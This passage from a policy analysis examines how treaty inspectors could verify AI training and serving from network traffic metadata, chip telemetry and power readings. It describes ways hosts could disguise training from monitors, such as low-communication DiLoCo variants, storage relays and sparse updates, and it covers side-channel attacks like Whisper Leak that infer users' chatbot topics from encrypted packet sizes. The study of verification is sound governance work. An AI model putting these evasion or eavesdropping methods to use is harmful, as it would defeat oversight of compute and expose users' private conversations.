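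When one machine processes the prompt and another generates the answer, the first must send the second its KV cache, the intermediate results that the model stores for every token. For a typical model with 70 billion weights, the cache is about 330 kilobytes per token. The agent sessions in the llm-d study all began with about 17,000 tokens of tool definitions. The cache for those tokens would be 5.6 gigabytes, nearly three times the prototype's hourly limit, while the text itself is only about 34 kilobytes at two bytes per token. The host could avoid many of these transfers by keeping a copy of the shared part of the cache on the second machine, but long prompts that differ from user to user would still require them.

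*When Does Distributed AI Inference Need More Wide-Area Bandwidth?* (2026) concludes that ordinary network capacity between sites is enough for short prompts on some models, but long prompts and agents can need much more.

Inspectors might still be able to use flow records to tell cache transfers from training traffic. A cache goes in one direction, from the machine that processed the prompt to the one that will generate the answer, and the timing depends on when users send requests. In training, the same machines send gradients to each other at every step. This test seems promising, but neither LLMPrism nor the prototype included it.

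Inspectors could also treat all the machines that share one copy of the model as a single group and measure only what enters and leaves it. Scher and Thiergart arrive at groups of 128 GPUs this way. But inspectors would not see any training inside the group. Running at full speed for 90 days, 128 H100s could perform about 10²⁴ operations. One treaty proposal, which Rahman (2026) discusses in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, would ban training runs above that size.

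### Training that communicates less

The most serious threat to all these methods is training that needs less communication. In DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, each group of accelerators trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the groups combine their changes. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried it with one exchange every 500 steps. Total traffic fell about a hundredfold, from over 10 terabytes to around 100 gigabytes. But the exchanges still reached 150 to 200 megabytes a second, which easily triggered the alarm.

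A determined host could improve on that basic version of DiLoCo. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 72 billion weights that volunteers trained over ordinary internet connections. Each participant had at least eight B200 GPUs and sent an update every 30 steps. The update contained only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes, with two bits for each value and 12 for its position. This reduced the data 146-fold, from 32 bits per weight to 0.22. The finished model scored 67.1 on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, against 65.6 for Llama 2 70B, a conventionally trained model from 2023.

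These settings imply traffic close to the prototype's limit. One update for 72 billion weights is about 2 gigabytes. If eight B200s ran at 40% of their maximum speed, 30 steps would take about 12 minutes, so each participant would upload an average of 2.8 megabytes a second. Sending an update every 100 steps would lower the average to below 1 megabyte a second, but would probably reduce quality somewhat. Downloads would be larger, because each participant collects everyone else's updates, but a host could reduce them by combining the updates first. A bigger group of GPUs would finish its steps faster and need more bandwidth.

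The participants also shared their updates by uploading them to commercial cloud storage for the others to download, and never sent data directly to each other. If a host did this inside a data center, the flow records would show many servers using a storage system, which is normal. LLMPrism's grouping rule would either miss the connection between those servers or, if it counted the storage machines, put every server that used them into one job. An inspector would have to look for servers that repeatedly upload and download similar amounts of data.

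The timing of traffic can also change. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) describes a method that divides the model into fragments and exchanges them one at a time while training continues, which replaces large bursts with a steadier flow. Each group also works at its own pace, so the groups are no longer synchronized. The method was designed to keep training going when hardware fails, but it would also help a host hide from an inspector who looks for synchronized bursts. All the groups still report to a central synchronizer, and flow records should show that pattern if the host doesn't disguise it.

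Scher and Thiergart tried to allow for such advances by assuming exchanges 100 times less frequent and 100 times smaller. Training Llama 3.1 405B would then need 13.1 megabytes a second instead of 131 gigabytes. For DeepSeek-R1, the same assumption gives 13.4 megabytes a second for training and 1.44 for serving, which reduces the ratio between them from roughly 100,000 to about nine.

One proposal is to cap traffic at 125 kilobytes a second for each group of 128 GPUs. This would slow even the improved training method about a hundredfold, but the cap is less than 50% above the proposal's estimate of the traffic needed for serving. It would also make pipeline training between groups too slow to be practical. According to the proposal, such a run could process only 12.5 tokens a second, or 1,250 if the host compressed the traffic a hundredfold, compared with 2.6 million tokens a second in Meta's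 training run for Llama.

Rahman's simulations also suggest that a strict cap could work. They cover a different kind of evasion, in which a developer spreads training over many secret sites, each with the computing power of at most 16 H100s. The hardware for a training run of 10²⁵ operations would cost $31 million with connections of 100 megabits a second, $119 million at 30 megabits and $2.8 billion at 10 megabits. The slowest of these speeds is close to the prototype's limit of 1 megabyte, or 8 megabits, a second. The estimates rest on experiments with much smaller models, and a host with larger groups inside a declared data center would need fewer groups. But if the estimates are even roughly right, the cost rises very steeply when bandwidth is this low.

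Rahman is much more pessimistic about watching traffic without limiting it. The secret sites he describes need less than 40 megabits a second, and he argues that they could disguise their traffic with pauses and irregular rates without slowing the training. This is a good reason to include a numerical cap in the treaty clause, because inspectors can check a cap by adding up bytes and don't have to recognize a pattern that the host has tried to disguise.

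### Reinforcement learning and LoRA

Reinforcement learning usually divides the work between two sets of machines, called workers and trainers. The workers generate answers with the current model, and their network traffic looks much like that of machines serving users. The trainers use the scores for those answers to adjust the weights, then send the new weights to the workers.

Regular deliveries of new weights could reveal that a data center is training a model, since an ordinary service can load a model once and keep using it. A full copy of a model with 7 billion weights is 14 gigabytes. If a new copy arrived every 50 seconds, each worker would receive 280 megabytes a second on average, far more than a service normally needs.

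But Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found a way to send much less. In this kind of training, each adjustment is so small that it usually disappears when the software rounds the weight to 16 bits, so about 99% of the rounded weights don't change from one step to the next. The trainers can send only the changed values, which reduces the delivery to 140 megabytes, and the workers still end up with exactly the same model. At the same 50-second interval, the average is 2.8 megabytes a second. With a delivery every three minutes, the average would fall below the prototype's threshold.

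A cap would be more effective against larger models. With the same proportional saving, an update for a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 would still be about 13 gigabytes and take almost four hours to send at 1 megabyte a second. The trainers also have to exchange gradients, unless they all fit inside one group. Miahi and Belilovsky reduced this traffic too, from 30.5 to 1.77 gigabytes per exchange in their example with a 7-billion-weight model.

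Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) shrinks the gradients by keeping the original weights fixed and training small additional matrices. For a block of 8,192 by 8,192 weights, a typical adapter might have 262,144 trainable numbers, or 0.4% as many. If a host used such adapters throughout a 70-billion-weight model, the gradients would shrink from 140 gigabytes to about 0.55 gigabytes. With eight-second steps and an exchange every 100 steps, gradient traffic would average under 0.7 megabytes a second. Many LoRA jobs also fit in one server, so they wouldn't appear on the network.

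Sarbakysh and Moskvin didn't test either method, and they acknowledge that interconnect limits may not stop either one. Some undetected fine-tuning could be acceptable under a ban on training large new models from scratch, but not under an agreement meant to freeze the abilities of existing models, because a host might improve them considerably through reinforcement learning. Scher and Thiergart also warn that if most of the computing in future training goes into generating data, limits on gradient traffic will do little to slow that training.

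### Comparison with chip readings and electrical current

Metadata other than network traffic can also reveal training. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) trained a classifier on nine readings that NVIDIA chips already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and data transfer. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around a GPU's power cable and measured the current 10 million times a second.

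*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates a single meter for a whole facility. Training alternates between calculation, which uses a lot of power, and communication, which uses less, and the paper's software follows this cycle even when its speed drifts. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead records the current during permitted work and uses software to flag anything that looks different.

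| Study | Without disguise | When the operator tries to hide training | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% accuracy over the whole data set | 95.2% on average for unfamiliar methods; 43–87% for unfamiliar attacks designed with knowledge of the classifier | Nine GPU models, up to eight GPUs at a time |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% accuracy | At least 99% detection for three methods; 48–88% for LoRA mixed with serving, or at least 98% with an extra rule | One H200 |
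| Kimpson and colleagues | At least 96% detection, with 1% false alarms | Best disguise hides up to 73% of five-minute periods, but at least 87% of runs are caught within a day | Simulated data center |
| Kimpson | One false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work | At least 99.9% of five-second periods flagged | One H200 with a very small model |

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier had a false-positive rate of about 3%. In a data center with 10,000 GPUs serving users, that could mean about 300 false alarms at any moment, so inspectors would have to combine many readings before acting on them. The classifier did better when training used several GPUs, which is closer to what a treaty would target. In those tests it caught at least 99.6% of the disguised runs.

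Disguising training also makes it less efficient. The methods that Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed training by 28% to 69%. In small experiments by Kimpson and colleagues, the most effective disguise required 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result. A host with spare chips might accept this inefficiency.

The traffic studies offer much less evidence about deliberate evasion. LLMPrism wasn't tested against any, and the prototype was tested against one basic attempt. Traffic would still be useful alongside the other signals, because a disguise that works on one may not work on another. Exchanging gradients less often makes training harder to see on the network, but the chips still have to do the training calculations, which affect their power use. Varying the work in each step can hide training's repeating pattern from a power meter, but it doesn't reduce the amount of data that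 ordinary training has to exchange.

### Which treaty questions can the records answer?

Metadata is most useful for putting an upper limit on the amount of computation in a job. Suppose flow records show that 1,024 H100s worked together for 30 days. At their maximum speed, they could have performed 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations with 16-bit numbers, or about twice that with 8-bit numbers. Either figure is below the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations for stricter safety duties. The inspector can conclude this without knowing anything about the model, provided that the records cover every connection and the host hasn't continued the same training run elsewhere. To detect a continued run, the inspector would look for large transfers to storage at the end of one job and from storage at the start of another.

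Inspectors can be less certain whether the job was training or serving. Heavy, regular exchanges between many servers are good evidence of training, but other programs can produce them too. Kimpson and colleagues found that non-training work with a similar cycle also set off their power detector, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin didn't test scientific programs such as weather simulations. Light traffic is good evidence against conventional large-scale training, weaker evidence against the low-communication methods, and almost no evidence about training within a single group.

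Inspectors can learn more by checking whether the traffic matches what the host declared, such as a service running a particular model for a given number of users. Kimpson showed that this approach can catch hidden work without examples of cheating to learn from. His software detected all 188 periods of training he had hidden among ordinary serving, typically within three seconds. Nobody appears to have tried the same method on network traffic.

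The comparison is reliable only if the recording of permitted work contains no hidden training. When Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm threshold, the software missed all of the best-disguised training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording and later run some known training, disguised in a similar way, to check that the alarm still worked.

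Metadata can't identify the model. Burst size may give a rough idea of how many weights it has, but two models with the same design and training setup can produce identical traffic. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say their method couldn't tell whether a data center was serving one model or another. A host could declare a model that had passed its safety tests and run a modified version that hadn't.

The training data is just as hard to identify. A model's gradients are the same size whether it is learning from poetry or from virology papers, so the traffic looks alike unless the host compresses the gradients in a way that depends on their values.

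The metadata doesn't reveal the purpose of the work either. In one of Kimpson's tests, the GPU did all the calculations for training but threw away every update, so the model learned nothing. The software flagged it just as it did real training. Traffic records would have the same weakness, because servers that exchanged gradients for a month might have produced a more dangerous model, a better spam filter or nothing at all.

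## What would the metadata reveal about the host's models and business?

Records that let an inspector recognize training would also let a rival estimate the model's size without breaking the encryption. The amount of data that machines exchange during training depends on the number of weights, so the rival would need only the records and some arithmetic.

### Calculating the size of a model

Suppose a host trains 64 copies of a model, each on a pod (a closely connected group) of 256 accelerators, and the copies average their gradients by ring all-reduce. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu et al., 2026) explains that the copies form a ring and cut the gradient into one piece per copy. The pieces travel around the ring once to add up the copies' contributions and a second time to give every copy the totals. Each copy sends 63 of the 64 pieces on each trip, so with N copies, each one sends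 2(N−1)/N times the size of the gradient per training step.

If the records show that each copy sends 1,595 gigabytes per step, the rest is short:

1. For 64 copies, 2 × 63/64 is about 1.97.
2. Dividing 1,595 gigabytes by 1.97 gives a gradient of 810 gigabytes.
3. At two bytes per entry, the model has about 405 billion weights, the same as Meta's Llama 3 405B.

This estimate of the model's size is uncertain because the records may not show how many bytes each entry takes up. *The Big Send-off* (2025), a study of communication in training, uses four bytes per entry in its example, or 4 gigabytes per billion weights. At that rate, the same traffic would imply a model of only 203 billion weights.

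Sharded training also changes the estimate of model size. Each accelerator stores only part of the weights and collects the rest from the others just before using them. Mehta (2026), in *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning*, calculates that full sharding sends 1.5 times as much data as ordinary data parallelism. For a model with 70 billion weights on eight devices, each device sends 368 gigabytes per step instead of 245. If the host in the example used sharding, its 1,595 gigabytes would point to 270 billion weights. But some systems keep the collected weights in memory to avoid collecting them twice. In *FCDP* (2026), this cuts traffic between servers by a third, back to the level of ordinary data parallelism.

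Detailed timing could answer some of these questions. Ordinary data parallelism produces one round of gradient traffic per step, while full sharding produces three rounds: one before the forward pass, one before the backward pass and one after it. A flow summary with start times would show the difference, but a total for the whole step wouldn't.

Mixture-of-experts models add another kind of traffic. In each mixture-of-experts layer, only a few groups of weights, called experts, process each token. The experts are often on different accelerators, so the accelerators send each other intermediate results and get them back. The amount of traffic depends on the number of tokens, not the number of weights. In an example by Avesani and colleagues, each accelerator sends about 44 megabytes per exchange, with four exchanges per layer for each batch. If all 12 layers of their small model worked this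 way, an accelerator would send 2.1 gigabytes per batch, although the original model's gradients total only 256 megabytes. Anyone who mistook this traffic for gradients would greatly overestimate the model's size.

An hourly total reveals less, because it gives only the ratio of model size to step time. In the 64-copy example with 10-second steps, each copy sends 574 terabytes an hour, which corresponds to a ratio of 40.5 billion weights per second. A model twice the size with steps twice as long would send the same amount.

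A rival who knows the number of chips can still use that ratio to work out roughly how many tokens the host uses per step, because training takes about six operations per weight for each token. According to *MLSYSIM* (2026), a study that models AI infrastructure, Meta's chips ran at 38% to 43% of their maximum speed when it trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s. If the host in the example has the same number of H100s and runs them at 40%, it must be using about 27 million tokens per step, whatever the size of the model.

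Storage traffic could remove much of the remaining uncertainty about the model's size. When the host loads the finished model onto its serving machines, each copy is 810 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, regardless of step time. During training, the host also saves checkpoints to restart from after a failure. By Mehta's count, the weights and the other numbers needed to continue training take up 14 bytes per weight, or 5.7 terabytes for this model. A rival who saw both transfers could check the two-byte assumption, because it implies that the checkpoint is seven times as large as the loaded model. A clause that coarsened the gradient traffic but reported storage traffic exactly would therefore do little to hide the model's size.

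### From size to architecture

Pipeline traffic could reveal part of the model's internal design. Each server passes the next a block of results, whose size in bytes is the number of text sequences, times the number of tokens in each, times the model's hidden dimension (how many numbers represent each token), times the bytes per number. In Avesani and colleagues' example, 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens, with a hidden dimension of 768 and 2 bytes per number, make a block of 50,331,648 bytes.

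Factoring an exact byte count like this one gives a clue about the model's hidden dimension. This count is three times a power of two. Engineers usually choose powers of two for the sequence length and the number of sequences, so the factor of three probably comes from the hidden dimension. A hidden dimension of 7,168 would produce a factor of seven instead. If the host rounded the count to "50 megabytes", the clue would be lost.

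Knowing the hidden dimension would help a rival estimate the number of layers. Mehta gives a common approximation in which the number of weights is 12 times the number of layers times the square of the hidden dimension. For 405 billion weights and a hidden dimension of 16,384, it gives 126 layers, the number in Llama 3 405B. The approximation will be less accurate for some designs.

Little published research covers inferring a model's architecture from encrypted accelerator traffic. LLMPrism comes closest. It recovers the parallelism layout but does not address the number of layers or the hidden dimension. No public study appears to have recovered either for a large model from encrypted traffic between servers.

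Most related attacks need access inside a machine. In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) measured delays on NVLink, the short links between NVIDIA GPUs, and read the GPUs' performance counters. This let them tell 18 scientific and AI programs apart. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips can encrypt NVLink traffic, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), but encryption alone wouldn't hide the delays. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) reports a similar weakness in encrypted transfers between a processor and a GPU. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less, so an observer might learn a transfer's size from its timing.

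The most impressive reconstructions use a processor's cache, its small, fast memory. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey, describes an attack called Cache Telepathy that infers the dimensions of each matrix multiplication. For the image model ResNet-50, it narrowed 6 × 10⁴⁶ possible architectures down to 512. An inspector with only network records couldn't do this. Still, the lack of a published network attack offers a host little reassurance, because the formulas above are enough to estimate the number of weights.

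### Which secrets would matter to a rival?

The records could reveal much more than the model's size, but a rival state could learn some of it anyway.

| Secret | What would reveal it | Value to a rival state | Other ways to learn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | Gradient, loading and checkpoint traffic | Moderate | Developers publish it for open models |
| Parallelism layout | Which machines exchange data, and in what amounts | Low | Planning software can reproduce much of it |
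| Step time and hardware efficiency | Length of bursts and the gaps between them | Moderate, or high if they expose a new method | Some developers publish averages |
| Cluster utilization | Busy and idle links | Low for a whole site, higher for single projects | Electricity use |
| Launch timing | A long job ends and many serving machines load a new model | High for a few weeks, mostly to competing companies | Leaks and announcements |
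| Customer demand | Connections and bytes at the building's edge | High if users include the government or military | Company accounts, in part |

The layout is probably the least valuable thing the metadata would reveal. *MLSYSIM* reports that its planning software, given the size of Llama 3 405B and the constraints of Meta's cluster, chose the same tensor and pipeline settings as Meta. It missed only that Meta also splits up long texts. A rival who knows the model and the cluster can therefore work out most of the layout without any traffic records.

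Meta has also published many of the facts a host might want to protect. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the model's size, the number and type of GPUs, the network equipment and the hardware utilization. But Meta released the weights, so it had little reason to hide the model's size. Avesani and colleagues found that technical reports on leading models often leave out the parallelism layout and network design or describe them inconsistently.

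Step timing is more sensitive because it shows how well the host's engineers use their chips. Avesani and colleagues demonstrated this on a small cluster with 10-gigabit-per-second links, using ordinary packet-recording software to identify bursts of gradient traffic. Averaging the gradients took 15% of each step with two GPUs and about 24% with seven. The seven-GPU cluster produced only 67% of the output that perfect scaling would have given. An inspector with packet records could calculate the share of time spent on communication the same way.

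A new training method could be the most valuable thing that timing reveals. If a host trained a model known to have 405 billion weights while sending a hundredth of the expected traffic, a rival would learn that this was possible and roughly how often copies of the model exchanged data. The rival would know the method was worth pursuing, but would still have to work out how to do it.

A site's overall utilization is harder to keep secret, with or without a treaty. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) points out that states can already track each other's investments in computing and power infrastructure in broad terms without cooperation, but can't reliably learn the details of each other's computations this way. A metadata clause would supply some of that detail, such as how many projects share a site and which one gets the most chips.

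A rival could easily use the traffic records to estimate revenue. Suppose a chatbot service sends 8.64 terabytes a day outside the data center. The rival could open an account, find that each token arrives in about 200 bytes of formatted data, and estimate that the service produces 43 billion tokens a day. At a list price of $10 per million, those tokens would be worth about $432,000 a day. Subscriptions and discounts would make the estimate less reliable, but the weekly trend would still be useful to a competitor.

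For a state, its users' identities may be more sensitive than revenue. Harack and colleagues assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for sensitive work and that treaties may have to cover this use. If the records included outside network addresses, a sudden rise in a defense ministry's traffic could reveal that it was responding to a crisis. A host could reasonably refuse to share those addresses even if it would disclose the size of every model in the building.

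### What packet sizes reveal about users' conversations

Packet records at the building's edge could also reveal what users discuss with a chatbot. Chatbots usually send each piece of an answer as soon as the model produces it. The standard encryption for web traffic adds a fixed number of bytes to each piece, so its encrypted size reveals its length. In an early attack, Weiss and colleagues used these lengths to reconstruct 27% of responses and infer the topic of 53%, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026).

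In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) of Microsoft tried to identify a single sensitive topic. They had a language model write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and asked 28 commercial models each version 100 times. They also asked up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted messages, and tested them on versions of the question not used in training.

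The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models, on a measure that rewards both finding the conversations about money laundering and avoiding false alarms. McDonald and Bar Or then projected the results to a network with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one about money laundering. They estimated that, for 17 of the models, an eavesdropper could catch a fifth of the target conversations without false alarms.

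The two researchers acknowledge that this projection needs some caution. With fewer than 12,000 unrelated conversations per model, the experiment couldn't rule out one false alarm in every 10,000 unrelated conversations. At that rate, an eavesdropper who caught a fifth of the target conversations would also flag five unrelated ones for each correct one. Even so, a security service could do serious harm with a list on which one name in six was correct.

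Chatbot companies have several partial fixes:

- **Random padding** adds text of random length to each message. It reduced the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9% for GPT-4o mini on Microsoft's service.
- **Batching** sends several tokens together. Groups of five reduced the score only from 98.2% to 94.8% for OpenAI's version of GPT-4o mini, but removed most of the risk for most of the other models tested.
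- **Fake packets** between the real ones reduced the score from 98.1% to 93.3% for OpenAI's version, and typically doubled or tripled the traffic.

OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft introduced defenses between August and October 2025, after McDonald and Bar Or had collected their main results. Some other companies declined or didn't respond. McDonald and Bar Or think that padding probably makes the attack impractical with current techniques, although better classifiers could change that.

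Later work shows that the traffic contains other clues. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 encrypted conversations with ten small open models. Using only the size, direction and timing of packets, their classifier identified the model with 97.7% accuracy. In a separate test, which used only traffic from the models' answers to questions not used to train it, the classifier identified the type of request, such as coding or summarizing, 67% of the time, against 17% for random guessing. In traffic from teams of AI agents, a classifier could often identify the kind of task, even with data from only one agent's connection.

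This qualifies the conclusion that metadata can't identify a model. Traffic between training machines may look the same for two models of the same design, but the way a model streams its answers can distinguish it from others. The classifier told a base model from a version of it with further training in science. An inspector might use these streaming patterns to check which model a service was running. But the classifier had to choose from a list of models for which it already had examples, and an inspector's list wouldn't include an undeclared model. The models also all ran under the same controlled conditions, and accuracy fell from 98.5% with five models on the list to 92% with 20.

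The clause's design determines how much of this an inspector could learn. Cleartext headers at the building's edge would reveal the size and time of every packet, which is enough for these attacks. Flow summaries leave out the individual packets, and a per-minute count for a busy network card combines many users' traffic.

Pouryousef and colleagues offer some evidence that traffic totals are much safer to disclose than packet-level records. Statistics about bursts of packets identified the model 94% of the time. Total volume and direction alone identified it only 30% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. A treaty could therefore ban packet-by-packet records of user traffic and require outside addresses to be combined before the inspector sees them. Inspectors would lose little, because they monitor the edge mainly to count the bytes that enter and leave.

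### Remedies and their cost to inspectors

The host and the inspector could also make the records less detailed, for example by counting only the data that crosses a pod's boundary. This would hide the traffic that stays inside the pod, including any pipeline and expert traffic. Baker and colleagues warn that this lower visibility may also make the records less useful for verification.

Reporting traffic over longer intervals, such as in hourly totals, hides the length of each step and makes the model's size harder to determine. It also hides the rhythm of training, but inspectors don't need that rhythm to check a limit on total traffic. Sarbakysh and Moskvin found that alarms based on hourly volume were more reliable than those based on momentary rates.

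The host could round its traffic figures by reporting a range instead of an exact number. By the earlier estimate of 10,000 tokens a second per GPU, a pod of 256 GPUs serving text would send about 18 gigabytes an hour. Ordinary training of the 405-billion-weight model would send 574 terabytes an hour, so even ranges as wide as 10 to 100 gigabytes would separate the two. But the low-communication version of DeepSeek-R1's training would send around 48 gigabytes an hour, which falls in the same range as serving. Narrower ranges, such as 16 to 32 and 32 to 64 gigabytes, would separate these too, but a rival could then work out the ratio of model size to step time to within a factor of two.

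Adding random errors to the traffic totals protects the host less than it seems to, because a rival can average them out. If each hourly total is off by a typical 50%, the average of a month's 720 totals is off by less than 2%, provided that the errors are independent and the traffic is steady. The host could avoid this by choosing one random factor and applying it to every total from the same job. The inspector would then need proof that the host chose the factor at random rather than picking a low one to stay under a limit.

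A related approach changes the traffic itself. McDonald and Bar Or describe NetShaper, a device that adjusts packet sizes and timing at regular intervals and puts a mathematical limit on what an observer can learn. NetShaper could suit the relatively light traffic at the building's edge, but inside the cluster, any filler data would take capacity from training and hide the traffic that inspectors want to count.

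The host could hand over detailed records after a delay, because information about launches and customer demand loses much of its value within months. But a violation could then be finished before anyone noticed it. In 30 days, 16,384 H100s running at 40% of their maximum speed can perform 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European Union's threshold for stricter safety duties. Delay also does little to protect lasting secrets, such as the design of a model that remains in service for years.

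The most private option is a threshold flag, which reports only whether traffic exceeded a limit. For a site that only serves users, the report might contain one yes-or-no answer per pod per hour. If the answer is always no, a rival learns almost nothing beyond what the host has already declared.

Flags also produce far less data, which limits how much stolen information a report leaving the building could carry. The table assumes a site with 100,000 network cards, one per accelerator, in 391 pods. Its last column gives the worst case, in which someone replaces every bit of the report with the weights of the 810-gigabyte model.

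| Report | Data per day | Time needed to smuggle out the model |
|---|---|---|
| 64-byte record per network card, every minute | 9.2 gigabytes | 88 days |
| 64-byte record per network card, every hour | 154 megabytes | 14 years |
| 8-byte total per pod, every hour | 75 kilobytes | 30,000 years |
| Yes-or-no flag per pod, every hour | 1.2 kilobytes | 1.9 million years |

A real thief who altered more than a small part of each record would make the report look wrong, so the true times would be much longer. But the first row shows why a host's security staff might object to detailed telemetry even if every field were harmless.

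Sarbakysh and Moskvin consider traffic limits to be privacy-preserving. They accept that the reports, depending on who sees them, could leak some information about the host's models, but think this would be easy to prevent. That seems right for flags and rounded totals but is too optimistic for detailed flow records, which would make most of the calculations above possible.

This privacy would cause inspectors to miss cases just below the limit. With a limit of 50 gigabytes an hour, a pod doing low-communication training at 48 gigabytes would get the same "no" as one serving text at 18. An inspector who received the totals instead would have an obvious reason to ask about a pod sending nearly three times the expected amount. Inspectors also couldn't reinterpret old flags if researchers later found a way to train with 20 gigabytes an hour, whereas a year of old totals would show which pods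 to investigate.

At a site where the host is allowed to train large models, the flags would nearly always be "yes". Inspectors there would need at least a rounded count of the pods working together, so they could estimate the most computing each job could have used.

The parties would have to fix the threshold in advance or restrict changes to it. An inspector who could choose a new threshold every hour could find the hidden total by repeatedly halving the range. If the traffic stayed steady, ten answers would shrink the range to about a thousandth of its original size.

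One compromise is to send flags immediately and keep the detailed records sealed inside the data center. The host would give the inspector a hash commitment to each day's records, so that the host couldn't rewrite them later undetected. If a flag came back "yes" and the host had no good explanation, the inspector could ask to open the records for just that pod and those hours, so the host's other models and customers would stay private.

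## Who should measure the traffic and sign the records?

A hash commitment can't correct traffic records that were wrong from the start. The records' accuracy depends on which device counted the packets and who controls that device.

To sign the earlier flow summary of A's 40-megabyte transfer to B, A's NIC computes a hash of the summary and combines it with a private key stored inside the NIC. The inspector has the matching public key, which can check signatures but can't create them. If someone at the host later changes 40 megabytes to 4 in the summary, the check fails.

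A valid signature is therefore evidence that the NIC with that key issued the record and that nobody has altered it since, but the record may still be wrong. If A sends 40 megabytes and the NIC's software counts only every tenth packet, the NIC will sign a record of 4 megabytes and the signature will be valid. The host could also delete the record. If the NIC numbers its records, the inspector will notice that number 20,513 is missing. But numbering won't reveal traffic that A sends over a second cable with no monitor on it, because that traffic produces no records.

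Sarbakysh and Moskvin list two claims the host would have to attest: that the monitor accounts for every link between servers, and that nobody has tampered with the figures. Signatures help only with the second claim, and only against tampering that happens after the device writes the record.

### Host software, attested NICs and inspectors' taps

The easiest arrangement is for the host to run the monitor. Sarbakysh and Moskvin built their prototype this way, and they estimate that installing simple software of this kind takes a couple of person-weeks. But because the host controls the machines, they call this version "trivially spoofable" and think an average developer could easily fake the readings. They see it as a way to build confidence within a single country. A rival state would have little more reason to trust the readings than to trust the host's own assurances.

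An attested NIC is harder to fake. Some data centers already use SmartNICs, network cards with their own processor and software. At startup, code fixed in the chip checks the manufacturer's signature on the rest of the card's software and blocks anything unsigned, a process called secure boot. The card also computes a hash of its loaded software. To get an attestation, the inspector sends the card a random number, and the card returns it with the hash, both signed with a key stored in the chip. The inspector compares the hash with that of the agreed software. The random number shows that the host isn't replaying an old answer.

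Attestation can reveal that a host has replaced the counting program, but not that the agreed program contains a mistake. The host also has the card in its own building for years, so its engineers have plenty of time to try to extract the key. And a government could order the manufacturer to sign altered software or hand over keys.

The third arrangement is a tap that the inspector owns, installs and seals. It measures traffic directly from the cable, so the count does not rely on the host's software or network cards.

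*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes using both hardware options. The scheme goes well beyond metadata, as the host would prove that a training run followed a declared procedure without revealing the model. They want an independent record of the network traffic because the host could otherwise invent a consistent set of records for a computation that never took place.

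Their Tier 1 is a physical tap owned by the inspector, and Tier 2 is an attested SmartNIC. They rank the tap higher because trust in it depends on physical control of a device, while trust in the SmartNIC depends on keys, firmware and a supply chain that a well-funded state might compromise. They expect hosts to deploy SmartNICs first, since these can be used in existing clusters while engineers standardize the taps, but they want taps everywhere in the long run.

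Taps for a metadata clause might be ready sooner. The main unsolved engineering problem in the proposal is matching the bytes on the cable to the blocks of numbers in the training run, and a tap that records only addresses, sizes and times can skip that step. Similar equipment is already on sale. Cankaya points out that the German stock exchange, where some traders have reason to hide what they are doing, uses dozens of devices to copy and timestamp all of its co-located traders' traffic.

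The table compares how the three arrangements hold up against different kinds of cheating.

| Kind of cheating | Host software | Attested NIC | Inspector's tap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host edits an old record | Succeeds unless the host has already committed to it | Signature check fails | Signature check fails |
| Host changes the counting program | Succeeds | Attestation fails, unless the host defeats secure boot or steals the key | Host would have to break into a sealed device |
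| Host adds an unmonitored cable | Succeeds | Succeeds unless inspectors find the cable | Succeeds unless inspectors find the cable |
| Chip contains a hidden function | May help whoever planted it | May help the manufacturer's government | May help the inspector, unless the host can check the output |

Only a physical inspection of the building can find the unmonitored cable. Neither tier covers the short links inside a server, even if every network cable is monitored. Passive taps need optical fiber, but the links inside the newest racks are copper. To tap copper, a device has to read the electrical signal and send it on again. Cankaya expects such a device to be costly, to need the cooperation of chip makers and to take at least a year before manufacturing could start. He also notes that Google can connect more than 9,000 of its accelerators in one pod. If the taps are only between pods,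 an entire frontier training run could finish without sending any traffic through a tap.

Inspectors could have NICs sign records for every link and use taps to check a random sample. If the host falsified the records for 1% of its links, taps on 300 randomly chosen links would have a 95% chance of covering at least one link with false records. The NICs would have to commit to their records before the inspectors revealed which links the taps had covered, because otherwise the host could correct just those records.

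### Checking a chip that only one side trusts

The inspector's tap creates a problem for the host, which has to let a rival's sealed electronics copy its traffic and send out reports. The obvious solution is a chip that both sides trust, but one may not be available for years. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) cites a survey by Ilhan and others, which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable attacker. An attacker could hide extra logic in a circuit design that the manufacturer buys from a supplier, alter the chemical doping of a few transistors, or swap one piece of silicon for another inside the package. Nobody can patch these flaws once the chip is in use.

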